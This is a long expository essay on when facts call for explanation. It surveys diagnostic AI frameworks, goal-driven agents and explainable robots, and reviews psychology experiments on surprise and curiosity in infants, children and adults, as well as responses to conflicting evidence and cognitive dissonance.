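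In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) turned the program's medical knowledge into a Bayesian network. They interpreted a finding's import as the probability that a significant disease caused it, given that the patient has it. On this reading, import differs from surprise. A harmless oddity that affects one person in a million has a surprise value of about 20 bits but a low import. This fits Baras's account, in which whether a fact is striking also depends on how likely it is to have a cause other than chance.

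However, import was only loosely related to this probability. One member of the team estimated the probability for 44 findings, and a straight line based on import accounted for only 41% of the variation. The rest may come from errors in that person's estimates, or from doctors also giving high import scores to findings that would be dangerous to overlook.

The network also allowed any finding to appear without any of the diseases that cause it, for example because a laboratory test gave a false positive. The probability ranged from 0.153 for a fast heartbeat to about 6 in 100 million for some findings, such as a blood culture containing the bacteria that cause tularaemia. A program that uses such probabilities can conclude that a finding has no medical explanation, or that the patient never had it.

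Unlike a surprise value, a finding's import score in INTERNIST-1 was the same for every patient, so it could not rise when the finding contradicted what the doctor already knew about a particular patient.

### What a diagnosis must imply and what it must not contradict

In 1991, Luca Console and Pietro Torasso proposed a framework for diagnosis in which users choose which observations to explain. Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, describes it for systems made of components, each of which may be working or faulty. It divides observations into three groups:

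- **Context** consists of the system's inputs, which a diagnosis takes for granted.
- **Observations to imply** must follow from the diagnosis, together with the context and a model of the system.
- **Observations not to contradict** need only be compatible with the diagnosis.

A small invented case shows why the division matters. A driver turns the key, the engine does not start, and the headlights are dim. Turning the key is context. The mechanic's model contains only these rules: a flat battery stops the engine from starting and dims the headlights, a broken starter motor stops the engine from starting, and if both parts work, the engine starts. The possibilities are:

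| Condition of the car | Engine does not start | Dim headlights |
|---|---|---|
| both parts work | contradicted | compatible |
| only the battery is flat | implied | implied |
| only the starter is broken | implied | compatible |
| the battery is flat and the starter is broken | implied | implied |

Suppose a mechanic requires a diagnosis to imply that the engine does not start, but only to be consistent with the dim headlights. Then a faulty starter alone is a possible diagnosis, and so is a flat battery. If she decides that the diagnosis must also imply the dim headlights, a faulty starter alone no longer qualifies, and every remaining diagnosis includes a flat battery, even though she has observed nothing new about the car.

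She should require an explanation for dim headlights if the model lists every possible cause. If it leaves some out, such as dirty lenses, the requirement may force her to blame a good battery. Console and Torasso therefore based their guidelines on whether the model contains all the possible explanations.

The choice makes no difference if the model predicts an exact value for everything the mechanic can observe. If she adds the rule that a working battery always gives bright headlights, the diagnosis that only the starter is faulty contradicts the dim headlights. She then has to rule out that diagnosis whichever group the headlights are in. Theseider Dupré proves that the choice makes no difference for all such models.

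Few models are that complete, often because they leave out detail on purpose. Theseider Dupré describes a tank in which a faulty pump reduces the inflow and a control system responds by reducing the outflow. If the model records only whether each flow is above or below normal, it can't predict what the level will do next. The pump fault is then compatible with any later change in the level but implies none of them. He therefore adds an assumption, for example that the outflow has fallen by more than the inflow. Together, the fault and this assumption imply that the level will start to recover. An engineer could describe the two by saying that the control system is compensating for the fault.

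A similar problem arises with human plans. In an example from Henry Kautz, a wish to get food implies that someone will go to a supermarket, but not which one. The plan is enough to explain why she went to a supermarket, but explaining why she went to a particular one requires an extra detail, such as which supermarket is nearest.

Requiring an explanation of every observation also makes the model harder to build. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013) notes that the model would need to describe both normal and faulty behaviour in detail. If only the abnormal observations need explaining, the model only has to describe how anomalies spread through the system.

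Observations that need no explanation can still narrow the diagnosis. When a car won't start, bright headlights need no explanation, but they rule out a flat battery. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (Roos, 1993) uses such observations in a method for finding faulty parts. When a part's output differs from the prediction, the method lists the parts on which that output depends as possible culprits. It then removes any whose failure would probably have made another output wrong, if that output matched its prediction.

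### Programs that explain what they did not expect

A program that acts in changing surroundings cannot wait for a user to sort its observations. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced an approach in which the program uses its own expectations instead. They tested it with ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events, in a simulation that the US Navy used for training. As Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe the approach, the program repeats these steps:

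1. Make a plan and predict the state of the world after each action.
2. Carry out the plan and compare each prediction with what the sensors report.
3. If they differ, look for an explanation, such as something hidden that affected the outcome.
4. Decide whether the explanation calls for a new goal, and plan again.

This is close to Peirce's rule that people need to explain only what they had reason not to expect. A discrepancy may also mean that the program has a faulty model of the world or has misperceived something. If it has misperceived something, Hyman's rule applies, because the supposed fact is false.

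Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues argue in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* that a program should not respond to every discrepancy. Unexpected loud music is a problem for someone revising for an exam but not for her roommate doing the laundry. They count a discrepancy as a problem only if the program has a goal that no plan can achieve without removing the discrepancy.

One example is a program controlling an underwater vehicle that clears mines from two areas of a shipping lane. On its way to the first area, the vehicle finds a mine outside the lane. The program does not expect this, but ships will not pass there, so it finds no matching explanation in its library and carries on. Later the vehicle finds a mine inside the lane, between the two areas. This matches a stored pattern in which an enemy submarine laid the mine, so the program adopts the goal of removing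 the mine.

The two mines were equally unexpected, so surprise alone does not account for the different responses. But the program may be ignoring useful evidence. If a submarine laid the first mine, it may have laid others in the lane, and explaining the harmless mine could have warned the program about them. It would be safer to use the program's goals to decide what to act on than to decide what to explain.

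Goals also affect what counts as an answer. Yuan and colleagues cite the computer scientist David Leake for the point that an explanation's quality depends on its purpose. A doctor explaining a patient's symptoms may want to know which disease the patient has, in order to treat it, or which risk factors led to the symptoms. A list of risk factors would answer only the second question.

### A household robot that explains surprising actions

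A robot that works for people has to anticipate what will surprise them, as well as notice what it did not expect itself. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) starts with the example of a person who asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. The person wonders why it did not go to the table, a question that contrasts what the robot did with what the person expected.

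In an online survey, 33 students, researchers and faculty members each saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read at least three of six scenarios. Each scenario described a household task and an action that people would probably not expect. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

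If their equation uses the raw surprise ratings, it predicts that 42% of people who are not surprised at all would want an explanation, rising to 89% at the middle of the scale and 99% at the top. So surprise made a large difference, but many people apparently wanted an explanation even when they weren't surprised. The evidence is limited, because the participants read about the robot rather than living with one. Every scenario also contained an odd action, so the survey provides little evidence about routine ones. And since each person gave several responses, the 120 responses provide less information than responses from 120 separate people would.

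The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for each action, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| the key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| those facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| only its overall goal | 1.59 |
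| only the action itself | 1.53 |

The low rating for the overall goal makes sense if people were asking a contrastive question, because the goal of clearing away the cups could just as well have led the robot to the table as to the dishwasher.

Wang and her co-authors then wrote a procedure for deciding when the robot should explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list, so it does not explain the same sequence again. If the lists start empty, the robot explains every sequence once. Programmers can avoid this by entering common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate lists for each user. So far, the team has tried the procedure only in a simulation.

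The list records only which action follows which, so it may not reflect a change in circumstances. A user who has learned why the robot goes to a closed dishwasher first may be puzzled when it goes to an open one first, but the robot won't explain this, because that sequence is already on the list.

The content of the explanation can also fail to answer the user's question. In the example with the cups, the procedure selects the robot's intention to open the dishwasher and the fact that it is closed. These explain why the robot has to go to the dishwasher at some point. To explain why it went there before fetching the cups, the procedure would also have to select the fact that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full.

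## Experiments on what prompts people to seek explanations

The survey about the household robot suggested that surprise makes people much more likely to want an explanation, though many want one even when they aren't surprised. Psychologists have studied the same link in infants, children and adults. Their experiments test what makes people look for an explanation at all, rather than which explanations people prefer, which Pacer and colleagues tested.

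### Infants and impossible events

Infants can't ask why, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. In a typical study, an infant watches a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall. When the experimenter removes the screen, the ball is either against the near side of the wall or beyond it, as if it had passed through. Infants usually look longer at the second outcome, which suggests that they expected the wall to stop the ball.

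*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of what infants expect from objects and people, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, the infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, a small effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate, since one of two statistical checks suggested that some studies with weak or negative results were never published.

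Infants also look longer at anything that looks new. In the same studies, they looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event that looked new than at the event they had just watched several times. But the effects of newness and unexpectedness depended on different things. Infants who had watched the first event until they lost interest reacted more to a new sight, but no differently to an unexpected event. Older infants reacted less than younger ones to unexpected events but not to new sights. So infants seem to respond to unexpectedness itself. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that it is still disputed whether they also want an explanation, because an infant might stare at an odd event without wondering how it came about.

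*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) reports four experiments with 110 infants aged 11 months on what infants do after seeing an impossible event. In the first, 40 infants saw a toy behave either normally or impossibly, for example by seeming to roll through a wall, or by vanishing from behind one screen and turning up behind another. Every infant had 10 seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden source played a sound, such as a squeak. Later she moved this toy and a new one together while the sound played again. Only the infants who had seen the impossible event looked more at the toy they had first seen move with the sound.

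Two smaller experiments ruled out simpler explanations. When 20 infants saw an impossible event and then heard a different sound in the test, they did not look more at the toy, so the first group had learned about the squeak in particular. When the experimenter taught 10 infants about a different toy after the impossible event, they showed no sign of learning, so the event had not simply made them more alert to everything.

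The infants' behaviour in the fourth experiment comes closest to a search for an explanation. Forty infants saw a toy that either behaved normally, seemed to pass through a wall, or seemed to hover in mid-air. They then had a minute to play with that toy and a new one. After a normal event they explored both equally, but after a seemingly impossible one they preferred the toy they had seen in it. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. They did not do this with the new toy.

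Banging a toy to find out whether it is solid, or dropping it to find out whether it falls, is reasonable. But each of these groups had only 10 infants, and the result for dropping narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The infants may also have been trying to make the odd event happen again, without caring why it had happened.

In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) raised that possibility and devised a better test. If infants explore a toy because they want an explanation, they should stop once they have one. In the first experiment, 46 infants saw a toy stop at a wall or apparently pass through it. The experimenter then turned the wall round to show that it was solid, and gave each infant 30 seconds with that toy and a new one. In two further experiments, with 20 infants each, the toy always seemed to pass through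 the wall, but the experimenter then turned the wall round to reveal a hole big enough for the toy.

| What the infants saw | Extra seconds spent on the toy from the event |
|---|---|
| toy stops at a solid wall | 0.1 |
| toy passes a solid wall | 3.8 |
| toy passes a wall with a hole (second experiment) | −1.6 |
| toy passes a wall with a hole (third experiment) | −0.1 |

The hole removed the infants' preference for the toy. Perez and Feigenson found that infants looked at both kinds of wall for about the same time, which is evidence against the possibility that they found the wall with the hole more interesting and forgot about the toy. Infants who looked longest at the wall with the hole were the most likely to ignore the toy afterwards, but looking at the solid wall had no such effect.

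This is the best evidence that infants use explanations, but it is modest. The difference between the third experiment and the first was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the time infants spent looking at the hole accounted for just 13% of the variation in what they explored. Infants may also have lost interest because the hole showed that the toy was ordinary, not because they had found an explanation they were looking for. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* similarly notes that curiosity in animals can be a search for novelty rather than for an explanation.

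An experiment with two-year-olds measured something closer to a search for a cause. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, some toddlers saw a light come on for no visible reason, while others saw it come on when the experimenter did something to it. The experimenter then pressed a button that the toddlers had never seen affect the light. Of the 16 who had seen the unexplained light, 11 looked from the button to the light, as if expecting it to come on. So did 4 of the 16 who had seen a cause, and 2 of 16 in a group that tested whether a button press alone would make them look. The toddlers apparently treated the button as a possible cause only when they had seen the light come on without a visible one.

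A few further studies have also found that infants explore surprising objects more. Perez and Feigenson's first experiment replicated the finding in the same laboratory. They also describe a 2017 study in which Sim and Xu showed 13-month-olds an experimenter apparently drawing balls at random from boxes of many colours. The infants spent more time reaching into a box that had yielded balls of a single colour, which is improbable but not impossible. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page lists a 2025 paper that extends the effect of surprise on infants' learning from the behaviour of objects to social events.

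### What preschool children explain first

Children who can talk can say which of two events they want to explain. Legare, Gelman and Wellman, in *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning* (2010), built wooden boxes that seemed to light up when certain blocks touched them, though an assistant worked the lights with a hidden switch. Forty-eight children aged three to five learned that blocks of one shape, called "starters", turned a box on, "stoppers" turned one off, and "do-nothings" had no effect.

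The experimenter then put two blocks on two boxes at the same time and asked, "Why did that happen?" without saying which block she meant. In the main trials, both boxes did the same thing, but only one block behaved as its shape suggested. For example, both boxes might light up even though one block looked like a do-nothing. A child who went only by what the boxes did would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

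The children explained the inconsistent block first 80% of the time, and three-year-olds did so as often as five-year-olds. Sixteen children offered an explanation at least once before the adult asked, and they began with the inconsistent block 81% of the time, which suggests that they weren't just guessing what she wanted to hear about. Children commonly explained the block by putting it in a new category, as in "It's really a starter; it only looks like a do-nothing." In a second study, with 32 children, the objects had made-up names such as "toma" that did not describe what they did. Inconsistent outcomes again prompted explanations.

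Something besides inconsistency also influenced which block the children explained first. Before the main trials, they saw one block change the light and another leave it unchanged, both as expected. In 71% of cases, they first explained the block that changed the light. They had learned to expect this change, so the preference cannot come from a conflict with their beliefs. They may have noticed a change more readily than a lack of change, or they may have treated an unchanging light as the natural state, much as Aristotle treated a cart at rest.

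By the end of each trial, the children had usually also explained the consistent block, which did what they expected (68% of the time, compared with 99% for the inconsistent block). But the experimenter had encouraged them to say as much as they could, so these figures measure what children can explain rather than what they wonder about.

*Young children revise explanations in response to new evidence* (Legare, Schult and colleagues, 2016) examines how children explain a person's odd behaviour. Sixty children aged three to six watched a video of two women, one who liked apples and one who did not. Both women then reached towards a plate of apples. The children tended to explain first why the woman who disliked apples was reaching for one, for instance by saying that she liked them now. The video then showed that she had been reaching for a cookie hidden behind the plate, and the children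 revised their explanations to fit. A second study with another 60 children had similar results when the new evidence was biological.

The preference for explaining change may last into adulthood. *Constant curiosity?* found that 84 children aged five to ten and 80 adults made up and chose more why-questions about things that vary than about things that stay the same. They thought explaining variation would be more useful in everyday life, and this judgment predicted which questions they chose. They also thought constant things had simpler explanations, but this did not predict their choices. The paper warns that people may therefore neglect important constants.

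### How well surprise predicts adults' wish to know why

The experiments with children paired a surprising event with an unsurprising one, so they provide little evidence about how surprise compares with other reasons for asking. Liquin and Lombrozo made that comparison in 2018, using questions posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, such as why ice cubes crackle when somebody pours liquid on them and why most pencils are yellow.

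Liquin and Lombrozo first tested whether people's judgments about what needs explaining match what they want to find out. Seventy-two adults each rated how strongly eight questions demanded an explanation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and later chose three to have answered. Participants more often chose questions with higher ratings, even after controlling for how well they thought they already knew the answer. The coefficient of 0.18 implies that each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing a question by about 1.2, an increase of 20%, although Liquin and Lombrozo describe it as a 120% increase in probability. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would roughly triple the odds, so the ratings predict what people choose to find out, but far from perfectly.

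Next, 74 adults each rated ten questions on how much each one demanded an explanation and on eleven features that might account for that demand. Another 98 adults did the same with different questions. The table shows how strongly some of these features predicted the demand for an explanation. A figure of 0.34 means that when a feature's rating was one standard deviation higher, the rated demand was 0.34 standard deviations higher.

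| Feature | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| the answer requires expertise | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| the answer would teach me something new | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| the answer is complex | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| the answer would be useful to me | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| the fact is surprising | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| the fact is new to me | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| the fact does not fit my beliefs | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| I can easily imagine the fact being otherwise | −0.04 | −0.01 |

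Surprise was a good predictor but not the best. Conflict with one's beliefs, which is supposed to make a fact surprising, predicted almost nothing. This seems to count against Peirce and Gärdenfors, and against Wong and Yudell's "map" account, which the item on conflict was meant to test. But that item asked how well a fact fits a person's current beliefs, and someone who has heard ice crackle all her life will say that the crackling fits perfectly well. Gärdenfors would have asked how well it fits the beliefs she would have if she didn't know that ice crackles, but the participants were not asked this.

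The result for imagining the fact otherwise is no more decisive against Grimm, who held that people ask about a fact when they are aware of an alternative. Real people had already asked all of these questions, so presumably somebody had taken an alternative to each fact seriously. The person who asked about pencils even added, "Why not a different color?" Having an alternative could therefore hardly distinguish one question from another. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that their choice of questions may have hidden the effect of some features in this way. They also note that their data are correlational, so a feature might result from the felt need for explanation rather than cause it.

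The word "demands" may also have influenced participants' responses, since people who say that a question demands an explanation may partly mean that it would take an expert to answer it. When participants rated their curiosity, their ratings depended less on whether the answer required expertise and more on how much they would learn and how useful the answer would be.

In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), Liquin and Lombrozo measured curiosity about the answers to why-questions in three studies with 867 participants. They distinguished backward-looking reasons for curiosity, such as surprise and novelty, from forward-looking ones, which concern what an answer would bring. Surprise, novelty and gaps in a person's knowledge all predicted curiosity, but the best predictors were how much people expected to learn from the answer and how useful they thought it would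 be. These expectations still predicted curiosity after controlling for the backward-looking reasons.

The importance of expected learning is partly obvious, because expecting to learn from an answer is close to not already knowing it, and people are seldom curious about answers they know. The finding about usefulness is more informative, because a person can lack an answer without having any use for it. Usefulness may explain why hardly anyone asks about the number of chairs in a conference room. Nobody expects the answer to help with anything else, whereas an explanation of why some people are allergic to cats would also help people understand the immune system.

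Surprise and expected learning are also hard to separate when people rate real questions, because a surprising fact usually shows that there is something to learn. *A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity* separated them by having people learn by trial and error and using a mathematical model to calculate how much there was to learn at each point. In two studies with 848 adults, curiosity followed one of the model's measures of what would maximise learning more closely than it did surprise or uncertainty. The task did not involve why-questions, so the results are about curiosity in general rather than the desire for an explanation.

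If surprise matters because it signals that there is something to learn, more surprise should not always produce more curiosity. Lewry, Gorucu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Minimally counterintuitive stimuli trigger greater curiosity than merely improbable stimuli*. They asked 77 adults and 36 children aged four and five which things they would like to learn more about. Adults and five-year-olds preferred unlikely things to ordinary ones, and slightly counterintuitive things to merely unlikely ones, but they did not prefer very counterintuitive things to slightly counterintuitive ones.

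People can seek an explanation without being surprised themselves. Liquin and Lombrozo's review *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* lists a knowledgeable adult's surprise among the things that make children want to know why. For example, a child who sees her mother stare at a thermometer may ask what is wrong, even if the child doesn't know what the reading should be.

### Surprise as a sense of difficulty

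Liquin and Lombrozo's participants thought that a fact needed an explanation when it seemed hard to explain, that is, when they expected the answer to be complex and to require expertise. The psychologists Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane go further and argue that people are surprised by an event to the degree that explaining it takes mental work. The usual view is that surprise comes first and leads people to try to explain the event.

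In one of their examples, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised few people because they knew she was old and ill. Michael Jackson's death shocked people because he was fairly young, was not overweight and should have been fit from dancing. People who knew about his injuries and how he medicated himself would have found his death easier to explain and, on this theory, less surprising.

In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, Foster and Keane (2013) tested the theory with short stories. In one, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach, dries herself and notices that her skin has changed colour. Some participants read that it had turned red, and others that it had turned turquoise. Both outcomes are unwelcome, but most people have an explanation ready for red skin and none for turquoise. Similarly, people can think of many ways to lose a wallet but hardly any to lose the belt they are wearing.

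Forty students read nine such stories, some with a familiar kind of surprising outcome and some with an unfamiliar kind. After each story, half of the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, and the other half answered two easy questions about the text. They all then rated how surprised they would be if the event happened, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Comparison | Lower rating | Higher rating |
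|---|---|---|
| kind of outcome | familiar: 3.92 | unfamiliar: 5.73 |
| task before rating | explain it: 4.40 | answer easy questions: 5.27 |

Both differences were statistically reliable, and explaining lowered surprise by about the same amount for both kinds of outcome. The students also agreed more about how to explain the familiar outcomes, which supports the idea that people have ready-made explanations for them. A second experiment, with 60 students, replicated both effects.

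The difference between red and turquoise skin is weak evidence for the theory, because turquoise skin is also far less probable. Foster and Keane acknowledge that a theory based on probability would make the same prediction, though they cite earlier work in which people's probability estimates did not accurately predict their surprise. Their choice of stories adds to the problem, because ten people sorted the outcomes by whether each fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is nearly the same as asking whether they would have expected that outcome.

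Gärdenfors's theory would also predict the effect of explaining, since it treats an explanation as lowering an event's surprise value. Once a student has written that Rebecca forgot her sunscreen, her red skin is to be expected. Foster and Keane reply that those who explain surprise by probability could accommodate this result but would never have thought of running the test. That counts in favour of Foster and Keane's theory as a guide to research, but it does not show that the theory is true.

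Their longer paper has a better test. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (2015), report eight experiments that varied the difficulty of explaining an outcome in several ways:

- Some varied what people could draw on from memory, or compared kinds of story that bring more or less relevant knowledge to mind.
- Some gave people part of an explanation, which reduced their surprise.
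- One tested whether it matters that people think about how things could have gone differently.
- One varied how many explanations people had to produce.

Across the eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people rated it. The most informative result is that people who had to find several explanations were more surprised than people who had to find only one, presumably because the task was harder. Listing several explanations should have made the event seem more probable and less surprising, because each one is another way it could have come about.

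Even this result does not rule out a role for probability. Someone who struggles to think of a third explanation may conclude that such an event can happen in few ways and was therefore improbable. In that case, the difficulty of explaining the event would affect surprise by changing how probable the event seems. To decide between the two accounts, experimenters would have to vary the difficulty while keeping people's probability estimates the same.

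It is also unclear whether the ratings measure how surprised people feel. Students in the 2013 experiments only imagined the events, such as turning turquoise. In the first experiment, they rated how surprised they would be if the event occurred, and in the second, how surprised they would be if they were the character. They could answer by predicting what they would feel or by judging how much surprise the event deserves. Writing down an explanation might change the judgment without changing the feeling, because a person who has just written "sunburn" may think that great surprise would be silly. Liquin and Lombrozo asked to what extent people thought "it is surprising that" something was so, which is even closer to asking how much surprise it deserves. Measuring physical signs such as changes in facial expression or pupil size, which researchers already record in infants, would help to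 separate the feeling from the judgment.

### Whether surprise can both start an explanation and depend on it

Foster and Keane's theory seems circular. They write that surprise directs attention to an event so that a person will explain it, which means surprise comes before the explanation. But they also define surprise as an assessment of the work "carried out to explain an outcome", which means it comes afterwards.

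The circularity disappears if people can estimate how hard an event will be to explain before explaining it. They do this all the time. A crossword solver can often tell at a glance that a clue will be difficult, though her impression may change as she works on it. Someone who reaches into her pocket and finds no keys may be alarmed for a second, until she remembers putting them in her bag. She looks for an explanation because she is alarmed, and the alarm ends because she finds one easily. If the keys weren't in the bag either, she would be more surprised.

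Research on hindsight, which Foster and Keane review, also suggests that there are two stages. In Mark Pezzo's model, an unexpected outcome prompts people to try to make sense of it. If they succeed, the outcome comes to seem foreseeable, and otherwise they remain surprised. Foster and Keane's experiments mostly concern the later stage, because their students rated their surprise only after writing an explanation or answering questions. A direct test would have people rate their surprise as soon as they learned the outcome and again after they tried to explain it. The first rating should predict how hard they try to explain the outcome, and the second should depend on how well they succeed.

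The most obvious basis for a quick estimate is how badly the event fits what the person already knows. Foster and Keane come close to saying this when they call the amount of work a stand-in for the gap between the event and prior knowledge. If so, their theory adds to Peirce's rather than replacing it. The event's conflict with prior knowledge makes a person notice it, and the difficulty of resolving the conflict determines how surprised she remains.

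An observation can be hard to explain without being surprising. Most people would find it very hard to say why a conference room has thirteen chairs, but the number doesn't surprise them. Foster and Keane retell another example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler, in which two friends watching American football see a player punt on third down. The friend who knows little about the game is not surprised until the other tells her how unusual that is. She could not have explained the punt before then, but it didn't surprise her because she had no expectation for it to violate.

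*Goldilocks Pattern of Learning after Observing Unexpected Physical Events* (Cao, Liu and Feigenson, 2025) reports experiments in which students watched videos of an object breaking between zero and three physical rules. An object might roll through a wall, for example, or roll through the wall, change colour and float all at once. In one experiment, 243 students rated how surprising they found each video and typed explanations for some of them. As the number of broken rules grew, their surprise rose steadily, but the explanations they offered increased at first and then fell.

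This pattern fits the two-stage account. Some conflict makes people start explaining, but too much leaves them with few explanations to offer, and they remain very surprised. The pattern does not fit the simpler idea that people explain more when they are more surprised.

Cao and colleagues also found a similar rise and fall in learning. In two other experiments, with 108 and 320 students, people learned a made-up verb for what the object did. They learned it best after two violations, so Cao and colleagues suggest that searching for an explanation, rather than surprise itself, helps people learn. The evidence for this peak is weak, because neither experiment found a reliable overall difference between learning with and without violations. The advantage of two violations over none was barely significant each time (p = 0.044 and 0.046), and it was one of several comparisons.

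The fall in explanations may have a separate cause. Cao and colleagues did not count answers that mentioned magic or video editing, because they wanted explanations that could also apply to live events like those infants see. But a student who watches a video of a toy passing through a wall, changing colour and floating has good reason to suspect editing. If more students gave that answer as the events became stranger, the count of explanations would fall even though those students had an explanation.

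## What people do with conflicting evidence instead of explaining it

Suppose a student watches a video of a toy passing through a wall and decides that somebody edited it. She has kept her belief about walls by doubting the evidence. People deal with conflicts between what they observe and what they believe in many ways, several of which leave the observation unexplained.

### Two kinds of cognitive dissonance

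In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed in his theory of cognitive dissonance that people feel uncomfortable when the opposite of one of their thoughts follows from another, and that this discomfort drives them to seek relief. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues illustrate the theory with Paul, who speaks passionately against cruelty to animals while eating a steak. Paul might feel better if he gave up meat, persuaded himself that ethical farming does animals no real harm, or decided that the matter was too trivial to worry about.

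Gärdenfors used the same phrase for how badly an accepted fact fits the rest of a person's beliefs. A person can have this kind of conflict without feeling it. The owner who asks why her lawn is wet, for example, may be comfortable.

The two kinds of dissonance also have different remedies. If a friend wonders how Paul can eat steak, learning that he grew up on a cattle farm makes it less surprising. That reduces dissonance in Gärdenfors's sense, but reminding Paul of the farm may not ease his discomfort. If Paul decides that the matter is trivial, he will feel better, but he will not have explained why he eats meat.

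### Conflicts that people do not see

In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to 28 students. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The first exposure lasted 10 milliseconds, and the exposures grew longer until the student identified the card correctly or had seen it for a full second.

On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They identified every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to identify about one trick card in ten even after a second.

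All but one of the students misread at least one trick card as an ordinary card. They might call the black three of hearts a three of spades, for example, without noticing anything wrong. Half the students sometimes saw a compromise, such as a purple six of spades. Sixteen at some point could not say what they were looking at, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

Students recognised trick cards much faster once they knew that such cards existed. Those who had seen no cards before needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. After recognising one, they needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed only 84.

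A student who sees a three of spades has accepted no fact that conflicts with her beliefs, so on Gärdenfors's account she has nothing to explain. Her expectations removed the conflict before it could surprise her. People can usually look for longer than a second, but that does not always help. Davidson had a whole conversation in his neighbour's house before he realised where he was.

### Conflicts that people see and set aside

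In 1993 Clark Chinn and William Brewer, who studied how people learn science, listed seven ways in which scientists and students respond to data that contradict their theories. They distinguished the responses by whether the person accepts the data, explains them, and changes the theory. The table adds an example of each from the history of science.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Example |
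|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the data | no | no | no | In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines. |
| reject the data | no | only why they are wrong | no | Many eighteenth-century scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folk tales. |
| exclude them from the theory's subject | yes, or undecided | no | no | For much of the nineteenth century, scientists could treat the jittering of tiny particles in water as some other field's problem. |
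| hold them in abeyance | yes | not yet | no | From 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly faster than Newton's theory implied, but most kept the theory. |
| reinterpret them | yes | yes | no | Some geologists who doubted that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs attributed the iridium in rocks of that age to volcanoes. |
| make a minor change | yes | yes | in part | When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and proposed another planet. |
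| change the theory | yes | yes | yes | In the 1960s, matching magnetic stripes on either side of ocean ridges helped persuade most geologists that continents move. |

When Chinn and Brewer tested the list on undergraduates in 1998, they added an eighth response, remaining unsure whether the data were valid.

The first four responses leave the supposed fact unexplained, but they do not all imply that it needs no explanation. An astronomer who held Mercury's orbit in abeyance could agree that it needed explaining and admit that she could not explain it.

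We also can't tell whether a response was reasonable from its type. The Academy was right about perpetual motion, but the scholars were wrong about the stones. Le Verrier correctly explained Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, but when he did the same for Mercury, astronomers searched for the planet in vain. Those who waited got the right explanation in 1915 from Einstein's general theory of relativity.

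### The evidence for Festinger's theory

Festinger's theory is supposed to explain why people choose the more comfortable of these responses. Festinger and James Carlsmith published its most famous experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. A third group told no lie.

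Afterwards, all of them rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. With 20 students in each group, the average was −0.45 for those who told no lie, −0.05 for those who got $20, and 1.35 for those who got $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to believe that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

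Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of money. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either reminded them that they could refuse or told them to write it. Most of these researchers took the theory to predict that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote.

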